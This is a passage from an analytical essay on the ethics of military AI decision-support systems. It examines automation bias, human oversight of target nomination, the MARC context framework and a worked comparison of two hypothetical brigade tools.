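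Deterrence deserves more consideration than Schwarz gives it. A country facing invasion may have good reason to match its enemy's weapons, and military weakness can also lead to civilian deaths. But this is a reason to avoid attack or defeat, and it does not show that AI makes planning more careful. The same reasoning could justify buying a tool that makes planning less careful, as long as the enemy feared it.

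French and Lindsay doubt that a state must copy its rivals. Being first with a technology has had mixed results: China invented gunpowder centuries before anyone used it very effectively in war, and Germany flew the first jet fighters of the Second World War but still lost the war. They recommend researching a rival's systems, including ways to defeat them, without rushing to field similar ones. This advice suits a country with time to spare better than one already at war.

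Some benefits of a military tool shrink once rivals adopt it too. Speed helps mainly against a slower opponent, while a program that stops a staff from mistaking a school for a barracks is just as useful when the enemy has one. Meerveld and colleagues rely heavily on outpacing the opponent, which is the less durable benefit. They could answer, probably correctly, that a slow staff facing a fast enemy will lose more soldiers. But if both sides automate, both may end up in greater danger than if neither had, so a state's reason to keep up is also a reason to negotiate limits.

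### When a human formally decides

Meerveld and colleagues can answer many of these critics by saying that they defend decision support, not autonomous weapons. This reply works better against some objections than others.

| Objection | Autonomous weapon | Decision support system |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is responsible | Strong if its choices are unpredictable | Weaker, because a person approves, but that person may be unable to check the advice |
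| Killing becomes systematic | Applies directly | Applies to target lists, but hardly to engine maintenance |
| People lose moral skill | Applies to those who no longer choose targets | Applies to every staff officer whose judgement the tool replaces |
| Speed crowds out deliberation | Applies once the weapon is active | Applies if commanders expect staff to keep up with the software |

The responsibility gap changes most, because with decision support the danger is more that the wrong person gets the blame than that nobody does. Someone's name is always on the order, but that person may have had little real influence over the decision. Filler warns of people who bear the liability without the practical ability to intervene, while senior leaders plead ignorance.

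Older experiments show that a human check can fail even when the human has full authority. French and Lindsay describe a flight-simulator study by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which some participants had an automated aid as well as their instruments. The researchers told them that the instruments were completely accurate and that the aid was not. People with the aid noticed only 59% of the problems it failed to announce, while people without it noticed 97%. In a small NASA study from 1992, three-quarters of crews with an automated checklist followed its advice and shut down an engine, although indicators showed that the other engine was more badly damaged. Only a quarter of crews with a paper checklist shut down that engine. Both studies concerned cockpits rather than headquarters, and the technology was primitive by today's standards, but the simulator study measured the kind of error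 that reportedly occurred before the Minab strike.

Klaus, in *Transcending weapon systems*, argues that decision support could matter even more than autonomous weapons because it can shape how armies use both weapons and soldiers. Officers who slow down to check its output may face pressure from colleagues. Soldiers who receive detailed orders through a headset may stop questioning them, even when they can see something the planners cannot. Klaus also objects that software which calculates expected deaths reduces people to statistics. This objection is less persuasive, since armies already use computers to estimate civilian harm, and a commander who refuses to look at an estimate shows the victims no more respect.

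### Whether the argument stops at support

If human weakness is a reason to bring software into a decision, it might also be a reason to take the human out. Heller accepts this, writing that people should be in the loop if we cannot trust autonomous weapons and out of it if we can. He adds that when a machine's advice is accurate, the human partner is likely to be the problem, because people also reject good advice.

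Meerveld and colleagues give two reasons for limiting AI to a support role, but neither is a lasting principle. One is that policymakers agree on the limit, which is not an argument for it. The other is that people outperform machines at some complex tasks, but the range of those tasks shrinks as machines improve.

Others do offer principles. Strawser defends drones but opposes autonomous ones, saying in UConn Today's *Zeroing in on Drones*, "You need to have a human agent involved who’s morally responsible." Miller argues that machines cannot recognise moral properties such as innocence and can only follow physical stand-ins, for instance by firing only at armed figures in a certain uniform. He would prohibit weapons that operate without human supervision but might allow some that a person monitors and can stop.

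Heller replies that the laws of war mostly depend on visible things, such as a uniform, raised hands or a white flag. He is convincing about telling a tank from a truck, but less convincing about *proportionality*, the rule that expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage, because nothing visible marks the point at which harm becomes excessive. If Miller is right about this, the important boundary lies within decision support. Software may estimate how many people an attack would kill, but a person must judge whether the attack is worth those deaths.

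If planners are too biased to make a sound plan, they may also be too biased to judge a machine's plan. They could still be useful reviewers, because checking can be easier than planning, and people and machines may make different mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 of every 100 targets nominated by software are wrong, and a reviewer with separate information catches 4 of them, so only one mistake gets through. This is a practical reason to keep a person in the decision, but only while the reviewer prevents more harm than they cause by rejecting good advice. If the reviewer checks the nominations against the same outdated photographs that the software used, all five mistakes may get through.

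## Applying the argument to a particular system

### How other scholars have used the article

Few scholars have cited Meerveld and colleagues' 2023 article, and no article-length rebuttal seems to exist. The most useful response so far is *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), which criticizes most writers for treating military AI as a single technology. A footnote lists the 2023 article among a handful of "notable exceptions".

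The article's praise of AI fits its examples, which range from terrain maps to engine maintenance, better than it fits the general claim in its title. Wood and colleagues argue that a criticism of one kind of system often does not apply to another. For example, Clearview AI sells face recognition, which may misidentify people, and may do so more often for some ethnic groups. Primer sells software that translates and summarises intercepted Russian speech. A speaker's appearance hardly affects this software, but it may wrongly flag a harmless local expression as suspicious. Praise for one system does not automatically apply to another either, since good translation is no evidence of good face recognition.

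Armies decide whether to buy particular AI tools, and hardly any has to decide whether to refuse AI altogether. This limits the defence of the title that someone could base on Wood and colleagues' own comparison of AI to electricity. An army that refused all electricity would surely be irresponsible, and the same may be true of one that refused all AI.

General rules are still sometimes appropriate. In a February preprint, Wood and colleagues wrote that people should "at no point" discuss or regulate AI as such. In the version published in May, they softened this to "in general" and conceded that the broad term may be unavoidable at the highest level of law.

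Some of the 2023 article's examples look different when considered as specific systems. It suggests that summaries from Quillbot and Wordtune, two commercial writing tools, could save planners time. Wood and colleagues warn that language models may drop a key term from a military guideline or replace it with a near-synonym that has a different legal meaning, which could lead someone to act illegally. They much prefer GAMECHANGER, a Pentagon application that mainly finds the relevant rules and leaves people to read them. Even software for engine maintenance has a weakness, because the data from aircraft lost to catastrophic failures is often lost too, and software trained on the remaining records may be least able to predict the most serious faults.

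### The authors' later framework

Two of the article's authors have since moved towards specific judgements themselves. *Operationalising responsible AI in the military domain* (2025), which Meerveld and Lindelauf wrote with colleagues, rejects a "one-size-fits-all standard" and asks what responsible use means in a particular operation. It proposes the Military AI Responsibility Contextualisation (MARC) framework, which describes an operation along three dimensions:

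- *Domain*: land, sea, air, space or cyberspace.
- *Type of operation*: offensive or defensive, each with or without physical force, or service and support.
- *Level of conflict*: peace, the "grey zone" of hostile acts short of war, or high-intensity warfare.

Five domains, five types and three levels make 75 contexts. An operation that straddles several of them needs a combined assessment.

*Context is Everything* (Meerveld and Lindelauf, 2025), a policy note for a commission set up by the Dutch government, shows how much the meaning of one principle can vary with context. Its example is transparency, which NATO countries expect of military AI. Currents, salt and marine life distort the sensor data of an underwater vehicle looking for mines, so its software can only identify an object as probably a mine, and it often has to react at once. Transparency here means showing an operator how confident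 the software is, in a form they can grasp immediately, with a fail-safe in case it is wrong.

Satellites move along predictable orbits, and a decision about avoiding a collision usually takes hours or days. Operators therefore have time to trace the calculation and audit it before and after the manoeuvre. A mistake could still destroy a satellite and leave debris that endangers others for years, so the model needs thorough validation in advance. A confidence score on a screen would be a poor substitute for that audit, although someone steering around a mine would have no time for a long audit.

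Human control varies in the same way. Meerveld and Lindelauf write that high-intensity combat demands full human control over weapons, but that people often cannot supervise every action of a program defending a computer network. For such a program, they propose relying on predictable design, traceable behaviour and oversight of the overall strategy. This is more informative than "(meaningful) human control", which the 2023 paper left undefined. The risk is that almost any commander in a hurry could say that speed rules out closer supervision.

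The framework does not show when refusing AI is irresponsible, because none of its three dimensions covers what happens if an armed force does without the tool. It can guide someone who has already decided to use AI, but it cannot show that they had to. However, if responsible use depends on context, irresponsible refusal must too, so the 2023 conclusion that AI is "necessary" across the whole decision-making chain is too general.

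A sound judgement has to consider the system as well as its context, because two very different tools can serve the same operation. Wood and colleagues deliberately concentrate on systems and leave most questions of context to others, citing the MARC article in particular.

### Two invented tools

Suppose an army brigade is preparing a land attack in a high-intensity war, and its staff can have two new tools. Both would serve an offensive operation with physical force, so both fall into the same one of the 75 contexts. Wood and colleagues offer a template for describing a system, which asks how it works, what it can do, where in the work people use it and who controls it. Filled in for the two tools, it looks like this:

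| | Terrain aid | Target-nomination tool |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Calculates lines of sight and uses a model trained on satellite images | Model trained on old target files, drone footage and intercepted messages |
| Capability | Ranks battle positions and routes | Ranks buildings and vehicles by how likely they are to be military |
| Step in the work | Mission analysis and developing courses of action | Building the target list |
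| Control | Staff choose the positions and send scouts to check them | A reviewer approves or rejects each nomination |

Five questions then turn the conditions for a duty into something a staff can answer:

1. What does the tool replace?
2. What evidence supports it in this context?
3. What does an error cost?
4. Can a human check its output?
5. What does refusing it cost?

The terrain aid replaces several hours of careful map work when the staff have time to do that work themselves. If they would have skipped it for lack of time, even a mediocre aid might improve the plan. The brigade should find out which case is more common, because comparing the software with careful work that nobody does would understate its benefit.

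Evidence is fairly easy to get. The brigade can have the aid and some experienced planners choose positions on the same ground from past exercises, then send people to see whose positions offer better cover. The ground should resemble the place where the brigade expects to fight, because an aid that does well on dry hills may send vehicles into a bog in spring.

An error could be deadly, because the aid might put a company in view of enemy guns, or route a column through a village and draw fire onto the people living there. But the staff have several chances to notice a mistake before anyone moves. An officer can check on a map whether a ridge hides a position, and a scout or drone can check whether a bridge is still standing.

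A good position that the aid left out is harder to notice. This is the anchoring problem from the helicopter example, except that software supplies the list. As a precaution, planners can mark two or three positions of their own before they look at the aid's suggestions, which takes a few minutes and also gives them some practice.

If the aid passes such a trial, the staff would need a good reason to refuse it, such as a security flaw or an enemy who can jam it, because without it they lose time and perhaps soldiers' lives. Refusing even to try it would be hard to defend. Meerveld and colleagues are most convincing in cases like this.

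The **target-nomination tool** replaces searching through footage and messages, and also part of the judgement about what deserves attack. Wood and colleagues see this effect on judgement as the main difference between such tools and software that only processes intelligence. They worry that people will use nominations to offload the morally and legally weighty task of choosing targets. In his own earlier work, *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025), Wood distinguished systems that extend human will from those that replace it. By that distinction, a commander who asks the tool to find rocket launchers in a particular valley is extending a decision already made, while one who asks it what to bomb next is mostly handing the decision over.

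Evidence of how accurately a tool identifies targets is hard to get, because an army may never learn what was inside a building it hit in an air strike. Testing the tool against old target files measures how often it agrees with past analysts, including when they were wrong. A better test would use places that the army later captured and inspected, but those may differ from the places it wants to strike next.

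An error can kill civilians, and nobody can undo their deaths. Wood and colleagues note that an intelligence program and a nomination tool may make the same mistake, but their outputs serve different purposes. If a general map mislabels a school as a barracks, someone may still correct it, whereas the same label on a target list could soon lead to an attack.

Whether a human can check the output depends first on time. Suppose the tool nominates 60 targets an hour and a proper check takes ten minutes, because the reviewer has to open recent images, look up what the building was used for and find out why the software flagged it. One reviewer can then check six targets an hour, so the brigade needs ten reviewers. With only one, the other 54 nominations each hour must either wait or go through without a proper check.

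The brigade could cap the tool at six nominations an hour for each reviewer. Much of the gain in speed would disappear, and the case for the tool would depend on whether its six nominations are better than the six analysts would have found without it. That comparison is a fair test of quality, and a seller who advertises thousands of nominations a day has not shown that the tool would pass it.

A reviewer who has ten minutes but sees only the software's summary can spend them rereading it without learning anything new. Some of the most important choices also come long before the review, such as which old files to train on and how high a score a building needs to appear on the list. For this reason, *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems* (Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues, 2025) argues that human agency has to run from before development until after use, and cannot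 rely only on the final stage of targeting. It identifies twelve technical, ethical, legal and strategic concerns across that period. *Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle* (Conn and Bode, 2025) likewise objects that most of the debate starts at the point of use.

The harm from refusing the tool varies most of all. If enemy launchers shell a town and drive off 15 minutes later, a staff without the tool may find them too late to protect the townspeople. A ten-minute check would still leave five minutes to act, and a vehicle that someone has just seen firing is a relatively clear target. If the brigade already has more valid targets than it can strike, refusing the tool does almost no harm.

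Using AI to nominate people as targets would be harder to justify. Wood and colleagues summarise press interviews in which Israeli analysts said that Israel's Lavender system scores individuals partly on their phone calls, their social media connections and how often they move house. Families in a war zone move often because they are fleeing, so scoring people on how often they move could lead an army to target those it should protect.

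The reasonable decision for the brigade might therefore be to adopt the terrain aid after a successful trial, use the nomination tool only for launchers that have recently fired, and refuse it for anything else until there is better evidence. Neither a blanket duty to use AI nor a blanket refusal would allow for these distinctions.

### Signs of a bad judgement

The most common mistake is probably to use evidence from another context. If a program matches aircraft to targets well in an Air Force experiment, that is no evidence that a brigade's terrain aid works. Kahn and colleagues point out that little behavioural research exists on automation bias in military settings, so a ministry will often be tempted to rely on research from cockpits or hospitals. Critics make the same mistake when they cite Lavender as evidence against mapping software.

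People can also cite large numbers in place of evidence. The Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile, uses software trained on more than 800,000 image frames, which Wood and colleagues calculate would be less than ten hours of ordinary film. The comparison is a little unfair, since carefully chosen stills can be far more varied than film, but a buyer can't learn from either figure how often the missile selects the wrong vehicle.

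Another warning sign is human approval that is only a formality. Küsters and Conradie, in *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, argue that the human in the loop of a military AI system often provides oversight in name only, because incentives, automation bias and opaque software undermine it. Official descriptions seldom help to identify this problem. Opinio Juris' *Do AI Decision Support Systems 'Support' Humans in Military Decision-Making* (2024) quotes the head of an American intelligence agency calling Maven a "tool for decision-making, not a decision-maker". That may be accurate, but it omits how long the decision-maker has to decide and what other information they can see.

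If reviewers approve every nomination, either the tool is excellent or nobody is really checking. A staff can find out which by planting some nominations that are known to be wrong, with a safeguard that stops them from ever reaching a weapon. If reviewers catch only 2 out of 20, their approval is very weak evidence that a nomination is correct.

A tool's use can also change after approval. Meerveld and colleagues note that AI-supported terrain analysis can help predict the enemy's most likely course of action as well as plan one's own. Suppose the terrain aid starts marking likely enemy positions, and artillery officers start copying them onto the target list. The brigade is now using the aid as a second tool for nominating targets, but approved it on evidence about terrain analysis. The brigade should ask the five questions again whenever the use changes, and after any major software update.

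Someone has to notice such changes and be able to report them. Bode (2026), in notes for a United Nations meeting, asks armed forces to set up channels for documenting concerns and risks across the chain of command. A paper from the Asser Institute, a research centre in The Hague, proposes reviewing failures after deployment and using the results to guide later use. According to the paper, initial accidents may be unavoidable, but such reviews should make repeats much rarer. That is a reasonable way to improve a terrain aid, whose early faults mostly show up in exercises. A nomination tool's early faults may harm civilians, so much more of the learning has to happen before anyone uses it in war.
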